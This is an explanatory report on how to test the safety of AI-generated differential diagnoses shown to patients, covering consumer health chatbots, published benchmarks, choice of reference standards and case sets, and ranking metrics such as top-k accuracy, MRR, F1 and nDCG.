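# Evaluating the safety of AI-generated differential diagnoses shown to patients

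## What a differential diagnosis is and how patients now receive one from AI

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually ranked from most to least likely. Doctors make these lists for their own use as they work toward a single diagnosis. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text that answer in ordinary language) reached the public in late 2022, and since then anyone with a phone has been able to get a differential diagnosis. The reader is now often someone without medical training, who may or may not be ill. A safety test therefore has to establish how readers act on the list as well as whether it is clinically sound, because a person can read a sound list and still stay home with a heart attack.

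### How a clinician builds the list

Consider an invented patient, aged 52, who has a burning tightness in the chest and is sweating. It started after dinner. The patient describes this to an AI system and gets back the following list, whose numbers are as invented as the patient:

| Possible cause | Stated probability |
| --- | --- |
| Reflux (stomach acid rising into the gullet) | 55% |
| Muscle strain | 20% |
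| Anxiety | 12% |
| Heart attack | 8% |
| Lung clot | 5% |

A doctor who heard the same complaint would think of most of these candidates almost at once, well before completing the history, and would use them to choose which questions to ask. Medical schools teach a standard set: when the symptom began, where it is, what it feels like, how bad it is, what brings it on or relieves it, and what else came with it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of a symptom-interviewing chatbot, cites older research that found 75 to 80% of diagnoses rest on history-taking alone, which is why a text conversation is a plausible way to reach a differential. But the most useful questions are those whose answers differ between the candidates. Pain that gets worse when someone presses on the breastbone points toward muscle strain, tightness that returns with every climb up the stairs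 suggests a heart problem, and a swollen calf after a long flight raises the suspicion of a clot that has travelled to the lung.

Developers of AI systems have copied this routine fairly directly. AMIE, a Google research chatbot, keeps a running differential and a record of missing information, and uses both to generate its questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use with clinic patients.

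Each answer then shifts the probabilities. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a finding occurs in people who have the condition, divided by how often it occurs in people who do not. Heart attack at 8% has odds of 8 to 92, or about 0.087. The patient now mentions that the tightness spreads down the left arm. If this is three times as common in heart attack as in the other causes (an illustrative figure), the odds triple to 0.26, which is a probability of about 21%. If the probabilities of the other four conditions shrink in proportion, heart attack moves from fourth place to second. Normal results on the right tests, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth, would then lower its probability to about 2.5%.

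Few doctors do this calculation at the bedside, but it supports their rule of keeping a dangerous condition on the list, whatever its rank, until something has excluded it. These are called must-not-miss conditions, which may be unlikely but cause serious harm if treatment is delayed. A patient whose reflux is mistaken for something worse spends an evening in an emergency department, but a patient whose emergency is mistaken for reflux can die. In the invented list, heart attack and lung clot together come to 13%, so if the numbers are right, about one in eight people who receive this list is having an emergency. The correct advice is to call an ambulance, even though the top three conditions, which total 87%, could all wait until morning.

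### Two readers of the same list

A doctor uses the list to decide what to check next. For a heart attack at 8%, the doctor immediately orders blood tests for heart damage and an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. For a lung clot at 5%, the doctor asks more questions and perhaps orders a scan. Reflux at 55% means very little to the doctor until those two dangerous conditions are ruled out. A layperson has none of these tests to hand and no training in considering dangerous conditions first when they are less likely. The layperson probably does have antacids, and sees a number beside "reflux" that is larger than all the others put together, so they may take the list as an answer. This is a hypothesis about readers that a tester can check, but it is why a score for the list alone cannot settle whether showing it is safe.

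Some researchers doubt that laypeople should get a list of possible diagnoses. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, argue that specific diagnoses are of little or no use to laypeople. They think urgency advice helps instead. This is a recommendation on where and how soon to seek care, which the medical literature calls triage. Their example, which is close to the invented patient, is someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should go to emergency care whether or not the cause is known.

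The argument is strong for emergencies but weaker for someone who has been tired for a month and will see a doctor in a few days. Kopka and his co-authors also assumed the claim rather than testing it, and used it as the reason to leave diagnostic accuracy out of their review. Patients do report benefits. A 77-year-old in Wisconsin told Scientific American, in *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*, that a chatbot's reading of her scan results had let her take a fuller part in decisions with her doctor. In the same article, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the trend generally healthy but complains that he can spend ten minutes of a fifteen-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice.

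### From programs for doctors to chatbots for everyone

In the 1970s, physicians and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, a program that produced differentials in internal medicine by ranking diagnoses based on findings a doctor had collected and typed in. The doctor could examine the patient and reject an implausible suggestion.

Web and phone symptom checkers gave the same kind of output to people who could do neither. Most of the checkers whose workings researchers have reported ran on hand-written rules, though some makers advertised AI. In a January 2017 demonstration reported by Fortune (2017), HealthTap's Dr. A.I. asked the user a doctor's follow-up questions, listed the likely and unlikely causes, and ordered them by seriousness. In that order, the invented patient's list would start with heart attack and lung clot, with reflux well below them. Public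 bodies also introduced digital tools. Britain's National Health Service launched NHS 111 online in 2017, and Germany's association of statutory health insurance physicians added a tool to its telephone hotline in 2021. About 7% of Germans use such applications, according to Kopka and colleagues.

Breda and colleagues put the diagnostic accuracy of these older tools at 20 to 40%, based on three studies published between 2015 and 2023. The tools' advice on urgency was more accurate overall but varied widely. Across the 19 studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, individual symptom checkers gave the right urgency advice in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases. Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another, which suggests that the choice of cases and the method of testing matter about as much as the software.

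Laypeople who judged the urgency without any tool were right in 47.3 to 62.4% of cases, so some checkers did worse than no checker. When the checkers erred, they tended to recommend more urgent care than the case needed. This reduces under-triage, meaning advice to seek care later, or at a lower level, than the condition requires, but it also led to unnecessary visits. An evaluation of the NHS service found no apparent fall in the use of health care.

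All these figures probably overstate accuracy in real use. Seventeen of the 19 studies had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias, most often because they relied on vignettes (written patient descriptions used as test cases) that experts had invented and made clear-cut. Real users type vaguer descriptions. The same review found LLMs right on urgency in 57.8 to 76.0% of cases, a narrower and somewhat better range, but the models were GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, all since replaced. LLMs immediately changed the form of the exchange. While a symptom checker led the user through fixed menus to a fixed report, a chatbot accepts any description, in any order, and will discuss its list for as long as the user likes.

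### What patients can use in late 2026

The product closest to the invented list is Ada Assess. Its maker, Ada, says it gives an overview of possible conditions, estimates the likelihood of each, and directs users to the appropriate level of care. Ada also says the software does not give a final diagnosis and is for non-emergency use. That last limit is hard to follow for a person with chest tightness, who cannot know beforehand whether it is an emergency.

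General chatbots have no such fixed report, but they will name possible causes for anyone who asks. Their makers have built health services around them and describe those services in similar terms:

- OpenAI announced a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026 and opened it to US adults in July. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* has the sentence "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."
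- Microsoft offers Copilot Health in preview to adult US subscribers of Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* invites them to talk through "what your symptoms might mean" and adds, a few lines further down, that the product is not intended to diagnose or treat.
- Amazon describes its Health AI as able to explain what symptoms might mean in light of a user's history. It rules out diagnosis "without the support of a care provider" and connects users to clinicians at One Medical, a chain of practices that it owns.
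- Anthropic told Scientific American that it neither designs nor markets its chatbot Claude for clinical diagnosis, and that the proper use is to prepare for a conversation with a doctor.

Smaller companies market the same service more openly as symptom checking. Verily Me, an app with an AI companion called Violet, left its test phase in March 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Verily Me*). Doctronic's entry in Medicare's app directory describes its AI as preparation for a visit with a licensed doctor. A customer quoted on Doctronic's own site recalls getting a list of possible causes with the reasoning behind it.

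Google has gone furthest both in disclaiming medical use and in offering possible diagnoses. Its help page tells Health Coach users not to rely on the tool "for any medical purpose". Yet in May 2025 it previewed an experimental symptom checker for its Fitbit app, which would ask a few follow-up questions and then suggest possible reasons for the symptoms, according to 9to5Google (2025). The SymptomAI study ran in the same experimental part of the app from June 2025 to April 2026, with 13,917 participants. AMIE also showed patients its possible diagnoses, as points to raise with their doctor. Apple is the newest entrant. On 15 November 2026 it released a chatbot as a research study, with medical content from the company OpenEvidence. Landi (2026) reported in *HLTH26* that Apple plans to recruit 200,000 Americans. The study will examine whether users trust and understand the answers, according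 to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

The disclaimers are relevant to a product's legal status but have little bearing on what a tester should examine. If a user describes symptoms and the product replies with conditions that might explain them, the user has received a differential diagnosis, even if the help page calls it something else.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 25% said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms. Only 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, so at least one adult in ten asks about causes but does not use a chatbot for that decision. More adults therefore use chatbots for the output that Kopka and his co-authors consider useless (possible causes) than for the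 output they consider useful (advice on whether to seek care). Nearly all who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but this measures satisfaction rather than accuracy.

Companies report larger numbers, but they count more loosely. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask health-related questions, up from 230 million in January, but these include questions about lab results and exercise. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, gives a clearer breakdown, based on over half a million health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026. In nearly one in five, people described their own symptoms, sought help with their own test results or managed their own conditions. Questions about symptoms rose at night, when doctors are hardest to reach.

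Some users will not see a doctor after getting the list, although the makers picture patients taking it to an appointment. In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 27% of recent users of AI for health information said they had not wanted to pay for a visit, and 14% said they could not pay for one, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026).

### Where harm can enter

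Things can go wrong at five points between the first symptom and the outcome, and a test that covers one point can miss a failure at the next.

1. What the patient tells the system. The 52-year-old may mention the burning and leave out the sweating. Ada warns its users that inaccurate answers can lead to unsuitable advice. The patient may also have supplied the crucial fact earlier. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of 15,555 real health conversations in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, rated roughly one in five as high-risk on the response alone. The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points once the scoring took in what the user had previously revealed.

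2. What the list contains. Heart attack may be missing from it, or so far down that nobody reads to it. Ada tells users plainly that its list is not exhaustive and that they may have a condition it does not suggest.

3. How it is worded. "Most likely reflux" and "probably reflux, but a heart attack needs ruling out tonight" are compatible with exactly the same probabilities.

4. How the patient understands it. One reader takes 8% to mean no. Another, with a harmless complaint and the same 8%, lies awake for a week.

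5. What the patient does next: takes an antacid and goes to bed, or calls an ambulance. A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a life-threatening lung clot, as told in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. His account is an allegation, and a single case gives no rate. Asked about the suit, OpenAI's head of health products, Ashley Alexander, said that treating chatbots as the whole story behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies, and that the company's latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. That percentage describes the advice in OpenAI's own evaluations. It leaves open how many people with chest pain would follow it.

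## Choosing the test cases and the correct answers

OpenAI's figure of 99%, like any such score, depends on what information the evaluators give the model about each patient and which answer they choose in advance as correct.

### What the system knows when it makes the list

A doctor writing up the invented 52-year-old as a teaching case would include the sweating, the pain down the left arm and an abnormal electrocardiogram. The patient, at home, might type only that dinner has given them bad heartburn. A system that always gets the write-up right could still get the patient's message wrong every time. Testers commonly present cases in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the relevant information someone has already gathered and selected for the system.

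| How the case reaches the system | What a good score supports | What stays untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full vignette, all findings at once | The system reasons well from complete, well-chosen findings | Whether it would have obtained those findings |
| Case revealed in stages | The list is sound early on and changes sensibly with new evidence | Whether the system would have asked for the next stage |
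| Conversation with a simulated patient | The system asks for the findings that matter | How real people describe symptoms and answer questions |
| Real patients | The system copes with the words people actually use | Rare emergencies, and any case in which nobody ever confirms a diagnosis |

Vignettes are inexpensive, every system gets the same ones, and the tester can include as many heart attack cases as the test needs. Each format further down the table is more realistic but gives the tester less control. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that results with simulated patients, an especially tempting compromise, did not predict how real users would fare. The most informative design runs the same cases in two formats, because the difference between the scores shows where accuracy is lost.

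### The 80% failure rate

The best-known result against AI differentials comes from cases that reveal information in stages. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with interactive teaching cases. In each case, the model first gets the patient's history and examination and has to give a differential. It then gets more information and answers questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, along with some miscellaneous ones. The team ran every case three times, which produced 16,254 responses. Medical students scored the responses against the manual's answer key, with one student scoring each response.

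The models did worst on the differential, where the paper gives failure rates "often exceeding 0.80", and best on the final diagnosis. HealthDay (2026) puts the failure rate above 80% on the differential and below 40% on the final diagnosis in all 21 models. Press accounts of the final-diagnosis results conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that only the best-performing models had a failure rate as low as 9%. So under the paper's strict definition of failure, the 90% figure applies only to the best models.

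The differential questions ask which conditions the doctor cannot yet rule out. Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, for example, asks "which of the following differential diagnoses cannot be excluded at this time?" and lets the reader select several. Rao and colleagues counted a response as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that listed heart attack but added one incorrect condition therefore failed, just like a model that left out heart attack.

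Giving no partial credit can lower scores sharply. Suppose a question has six options (an illustrative number) and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right on 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of questions, so it fails about 82%. According to the website of the physician Peter Attia, the models' accuracy on the differential was around 75% before the no-partial-credit rule. A failure rate of 82% and an accuracy of 75% could therefore describe the same answers. A question about the final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so the rule lowers scores much less there.

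The rule explains only part of the gap. In the paper's regression, which used the proportion correct, scores were 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) had tested an early ChatGPT on 36 cases from the same manual, with a point for each correct decision. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on the differential and 76.9% on the final diagnosis. Some of this difference arises because the final diagnosis comes after the test results, which makes it easier for anyone.

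The failure rate in the 2026 paper does not establish its conclusion that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers", because a model that keeps one condition too many also fails. No doctors answered the questions, so nobody knows how often a doctor would fail under the same rule. For a list that patients will read, testers need to count dangerous conditions left out separately from needless ones included.

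The paper also introduces a summary score, PrIME-LLM. It plots a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on the five spokes of a radar chart, then divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With evenly spaced spokes this reduces to

PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

where each r is the accuracy in one domain. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78, a wider spread than their overall accuracy of 0.81 to 0.90, and the authors argue that the score rewards balanced competence. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with 0.81 in every domain gets 0.66, and one with 0.90 in every domain gets 0.81. The penalty for imbalance is tiny: a model with four perfect domains and one at 0.50 also averages 0.90, and it scores 0.80. The score and plain accuracy rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation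 of 0.98), so a tester loses little by ignoring PrIME-LLM and reading the differential result directly.

The study set a baseline, but most of the models it tested now have newer successors from the same makers. The team left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search. Even so, models designed for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the rest. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), family doctor Susana Manso García praised the study's design. She also noted that scoring by students introduces some subjectivity and that the vignettes leave out the interaction between doctor and patient.

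*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with more lenient scoring. It tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each piece of information. They averaged 66.6% on diagnosis but 43.6% on reasoning about the alternatives, which was the weakest component for all 32. Models that requested more of the available data did better overall (a correlation of 0.69), yet in the last round the models obtained only about a quarter of it. Twenty blood-cancer cases are limited evidence about common complaints such as a sore throat, but the results suggest that models stop requesting information too soon, a problem that can't be detected when the test gives them the full vignette.

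### What the interview costs

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a much larger set of 1,000 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine. It split each report into a script for a simulated patient, a file of every examination and test result, and the final diagnosis. The model under test starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. At each of up to 50 turns, it can question the patient, request a test or commit to a diagnosis. The simulated patient answers only what the model asks, and the file returns only results that the treating doctors obtained. In a second run, the model receives the entire script and file at once.

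All seven models were 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points less accurate when they had to conduct the encounter. To find out why, the researchers removed the diagnoses from the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, and had the other six models diagnose from those transcripts.

| Model | Whole case at once | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
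| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

For the weakest models, most of the loss came from questions they didn't ask. Llama 4 Scout recovered 24 of its 34 lost points when it worked from transcripts by GLM, a better interviewer. GPT-6 Luna recovered only 9 of its 36, and DeepSeek 4 of its 25. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to evidence that even GLM never elicited. This is plausible, but the models may also have struggled because a transcript is a long, wandering dialogue rather than an orderly document like the full case. Earlier research cited by Braitsch and colleagues found that LLMs do worse when instructions arrive over many turns. Rewriting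 GLM's transcripts as short vignettes and running the models again would separate the effect of missing facts from that of faulty reasoning over a conversation.

Asking more was not enough either. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all 50 turns and finished more than 20 points apart.

The size of the loss will not carry over directly to a patient-facing product. The full cases contain scans and biopsies, so part of the loss comes from tests the model never ordered, and a person at home has no biopsy to report. The scores also count a diagnosis as correct if it falls in the right disease category. When only exact diagnoses counted, GLM scored 36.6% from its own interviews. The seven models did not include the largest reasoning models, and the researchers name testing those as a next step.

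*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models leave relevant questions unasked. It scored 12 models as they interviewed simulated patients built from the records of 437 people in a critical-care database. Every model scored at least 4.43 out of 5 for questioning skill, but none scored above 3.02 for how much of the relevant information it covered. GPT-5.5 had the highest questioning score, 4.99, but omitted past medical history in 93% of consultations. Nearly all the models failed more than 90% of the time to follow up uncertain answers. A few fluent, professional transcripts are therefore weak evidence that a system asked the right questions.

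### Where the correct answer comes from

A reference standard is the answer that testers score the list against. It can also be wrong, and different kinds of reference standard are prone to different errors.

| Reference standard | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis from later records | Loses people who recovered or never came back |
| A doctor's untested presumption | Rewards agreement with the doctor, including shared mistakes |
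| The patient's own report | Depends on memory and on what the patient understood |
| Union of several doctors' lists | Gets longer with every doctor who joins |
| Agreement among models | Turns a common error into the correct answer |

Later records are the strongest of these, though they are more reliable for some diagnoses than others. AMIE's evaluators, for example, reviewed patients' charts eight weeks after the visit. A hospital confirms a heart attack with a blood test, but a doctor who suspects reflux will often suggest antacids and see whether they help. If testers keep only confirmed diagnoses, the set will be full of serious illness, and they can't tell how often the system frightens people who have nothing much wrong. Including presumed diagnoses fixes this, but then the test partly measures whether the system agrees with doctors. The set should include both kinds of case, each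 labelled with the basis for its diagnosis.

Self-report makes large studies possible. Breda and colleagues used it for SymptomAI's users. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) surveyed 2,000 consumers, asking them to describe a past illness in their own words and give the diagnosis they eventually received. They already knew the diagnosis when they described their symptoms, so their descriptions may be easier to diagnose than what they would have typed at the time. Someone who has since learned that it was gallstones, for example, will probably remember to mention the fatty meal.

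A panel's list avoids the wait for an outcome and suits the question better, since a differential is supposed to contain several conditions. But if three doctors list five conditions each and name nine different ones between them, a system that shows five can cover at most 56% of the nine, however good it is. Counting anything a doctor mentioned as correct is too lenient, because a single doctor's eccentric suggestion would qualify. A panel should therefore separate the conditions a good list must contain from those it may contain. Raters also need to be blind to where a list came from. Brodeur and colleagues had a model rewrite the doctors' and AMIE's lists in one format, with the content and order unchanged, so that style would not reveal the source.

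Using agreement among models to set the correct answer takes little effort, but models are trained on overlapping text and can share a mistake. A system that gives the right diagnosis then loses points. Rao and colleagues raise a related objection to benchmarks in which LLMs write the cases and the scoring rules. Using a model only to judge whether two diagnoses match is less risky, provided clinicians check a sample of its judgements. Braitsch and colleagues checked their model's judgements against those of one haematologist.

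Even with a correct answer key, evaluators still have to decide how closely a diagnosis must match it. In a study summarised by epocrates, OpenAI's o1 model, since replaced, listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases, or 97.9% if near misses count. In the blood-cancer study, half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round were no longer fully correct by the third, mainly because the later key included the molecular subtype. A patient deciding whether to see a doctor does not need that detail.

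The wording of an answer key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against Australian clinical policy, reports that its software marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key had an underscore between the words. After the researchers gave nine such questions explicit answer options, apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77. They found the problem by reading the failures by hand, which any tester can do.

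### Scoring what was knowable

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Suppose the 52-year-old turns out to have a torn aorta, the main artery from the heart. A reviewer who knows this will find the clue in the conversation and fault the list for missing it. Another patient could have typed the same words and had reflux, and the same list would then look fine. A score based only on the outcome therefore depends on luck as well as on the quality of the list.

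In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose scoring a differential only on the evidence available when the system made it. Before seeing any output, clinicians would write an answer key for each case, listing the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous conditions that resemble them. A defensible list would then not lose points just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top.

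Taken alone, this would reward a system that asks nothing, since little can be known from one sentence. The rubric therefore scores the system's questions separately. The key lists the essential questions, and a system that misses any of them can score at most 2 out of 5 for information-seeking, however many other good questions it asks. If the system asked properly and the simulated patient wrongly withheld the answer, the fault is attributed to the simulator. Safety-critical errors are flagged separately, and high scores elsewhere do not remove the flag.

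The proposal's drawback is that it relies on judgement. Doctors will disagree about whether a heart attack was "knowable" from a given conversation in a way that they will not disagree about a blood test. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric, and they note that an older tool for assessing reasoning reached only fair-to-good agreement even with trained examiners. A sensible tester will keep both scores. Scoring against the outcome measures how often people with a disease receive a list that contains it, and scoring against the decision-point key shows whether the system could have done better.

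SymptomAI's evaluators did something similar with real cases. Clinicians answered some questions about a conversation before learning the patient's reported diagnosis. After learning it, they said what information was missing if the conversation did not support that diagnosis.

### Which patients are in the set

The New England Journal cases are meant to teach doctors, and they lean heavily toward infectious disease (236 of 1,000), cancer (175) and blood disorders (89). Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache have a common condition. The mix of common and rare cases can greatly change the overall score. Suppose a system is right in 90% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. It would score 65% on a test set that is half rare cases, but 89% in use if 2% of cases were rare. The 89% figure is closer to the typical user's experience, but it barely reflects the failures on rare disease, so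 testers should report the two groups separately.

Rare failures may also not show up in a small test set. If a system misses nothing in 29 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. It takes around 300 cases without a miss to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

Test cases routinely leave some people out. Ravenda and colleagues excluded patients who could not speak for themselves and ran every encounter in English. The consumer survey had an upper age limit of 65. The MSD Manual cases show diseases in their classic form, as Rao's team acknowledged in 2023, and atypical presentations might expose different errors. Language alone can change the result. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared answers to 180 vignettes in two languages, and two physicians independently rated each answer. Local cases help fill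 the gaps. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 scenarios at random from 5,107 Kenyan scenarios covering 12 areas of nursing competence.

A model may also have been trained on the test cases. Of the 36 MSD vignettes in the 2023 study, 34 were online before ChatGPT's training data ended. The Hx2Dx reports go back to 1992, and its researchers argue that the conversational format reduces the problem because the model is never given the whole case. That is probably right for the conversation score, but it makes the comparison with full case reports less fair. A full report is more likely than a one-sentence referral to trigger recall, which would raise the full-report score and exaggerate the loss in conversation. Splitting the results by publication date, as the researchers suggest,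 would show how much this matters.

### A specification for the case set

1. State who will use the product and give the system only what that person could know. For most products this means the history, with no examination findings and no test results unless the user can upload them.

2. Build two sets. Draw one at random from the opening messages of real users, with their consent, and fill the other with must-not-miss conditions in both typical and atypical forms. Never average the two.

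3. Run each case as a complete history and again as a conversation, and keep the transcripts. Add real patients before release, because neither format shows what they will type.

4. Have at least two clinicians write each key independently, before any output exists. It should name the conditions a good list must contain, those it may contain, and the questions the system has to ask. Publish how often the clinicians disagreed.

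5. Record the eventual diagnosis separately, with how it was established, how long the follow-up lasted and how many patients dropped out of it.

6. Fix in advance how specific a diagnosis has to be, and count omissions and additions separately. Clinicians who do not know which system wrote a list should reread a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

7. Include children whose parents do the typing, people over 65, people with several illnesses, and every language the product supports. Give the number of cases in each group beside its score.

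8. Write new cases, or take them from records that postdate the model's training data, and keep them off the web. Replace any case once a developer has used it to improve the system.

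## Scoring the ranked list

Once the cases and answer keys are ready, the tester scores each list, usually with a formula from search engines or other ranking software. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of such formulas, recommends ones that give more weight to the top of the list when users mostly look at the top results. These suit a restaurant search, but a person with chest tightness who reads only the top line may miss a heart attack listed further down. The tester should therefore know how each score can rise without the list becoming any safer.

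### When one diagnosis is correct

Top-k accuracy is the simplest score:

top-k accuracy = cases with the correct diagnosis in the first k items / all cases

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of the position:

MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1/rankᵢ)

Here N is the number of cases and rankᵢ is the position of the correct diagnosis in case i. The correct diagnosis scores 1 in first place, ½ in second and ⅓ in third, and a list without it scores 0.

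Brodeur and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both for AMIE, whose lists two physicians compared with the final diagnoses of 98 clinic patients.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Patients | Running total | Top-k accuracy | Added to the MRR sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 56.1% | 55.00 |
| 2 | 13 | 68 | 69.4% | 6.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 73 | 74.5% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 78 | 79.6% | 1.25 |
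| 5 | 5 | 83 | 84.7% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 85 | 86.7% | 0.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 88 | 89.8% | 0.43 |
| Not on the list | 10 | | | 0 |

AMIE's top-1 accuracy was therefore 56%, its top-3 about 75% and its top-7 90%. The last column adds up to 66.18, and dividing that by 98 gives an MRR of about 0.68.

With 98 patients, these figures are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p of N patients is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives 66% to 83% for top-3 accuracy. Another system that scored 80% on as many patients would not be clearly better.

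Top-k accuracy ignores order within the first k items, so a heart attack in seventh place counts as much toward top-7 accuracy as one in first place. A developer can also raise it by filling spare places with the most common diagnoses. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) rewards order, but it gives most of the reward at the top of the list. Moving reflux from second place to first for one patient adds 0.5 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, while adding a missing heart attack in fifth place for another adds only 0.2. A developer who tunes a system for MRR will therefore do better by improving the ranking in common cases.

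### When several diagnoses are acceptable

An answer key often names several conditions. If A is the set of conditions in the key, L is the set on the list, and |A ∩ L| is the number in both, then:

precision = |A ∩ L| / |L|

recall = |A ∩ L| / |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is higher when the list has fewer needless entries, so a system can easily raise it by listing fewer diagnoses. Recall is higher when the list is more complete, which is easy to achieve by listing more. F1 combines the two, so a system has to do reasonably well on both to get a high score.

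F1 still doesn't account for how dangerous a missed condition is. Suppose the answer key for the invented 52-year-old lists reflux, heart attack, lung clot and torn aorta. The original list of five contains three of these, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67. Cutting the list to reflux and lung clot raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 1/2, which leaves F1 at 0.67 even though the list no longer includes heart attack.

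*Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025) calculates recall and precision for one disease at a time, which comes closer to measuring safety. Recall for heart attack is the share of heart attack patients whose list includes it. Precision is the share of people shown "heart attack" who are having one. If a system lists heart attack at 8% and the estimate is right, about 92% of the people who see that estimate are not having one. A good list should therefore have low precision for a dangerous but unlikely condition.

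Some keys also grade conditions by relevance. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the grades and gives less weight to each lower position. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible list gives a normalised score between 0 and 1:

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / best possible DCG@k

*MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 625 difficult case reports with medical images, gave the primary diagnosis a grade of 2, the patient's other diagnoses 1, and everything else 0. The logarithm discounts lower ranks less steeply than MRR does. With a single correct answer, second place earns 0.63 and fifth place 0.39. Adding a missing heart attack in fifth place is now worth slightly more than moving reflux from second to first (0.39 against 0.37). This is an improvement on MRR, but it hardly reflects how much more the heart attack matters to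 patients. The score also depends heavily on who sets the grades. If the tester grades by likelihood, a heart attack with an 8% probability gets a low grade, and a system loses few points for leaving it out.

### How long the list may be

Each extra item gives a system another chance to include the right diagnosis, so recall can't fall, but precision usually does. Extending AMIE's lists from three items to seven added the correct diagnosis for 15 more patients. If every list had seven items, the extension added 392 conditions across the 98 patients, or about 25 wrong ones for each right one gained. Some of the wrong ones were surely worth mentioning, but a layperson has to make sense of all of them.

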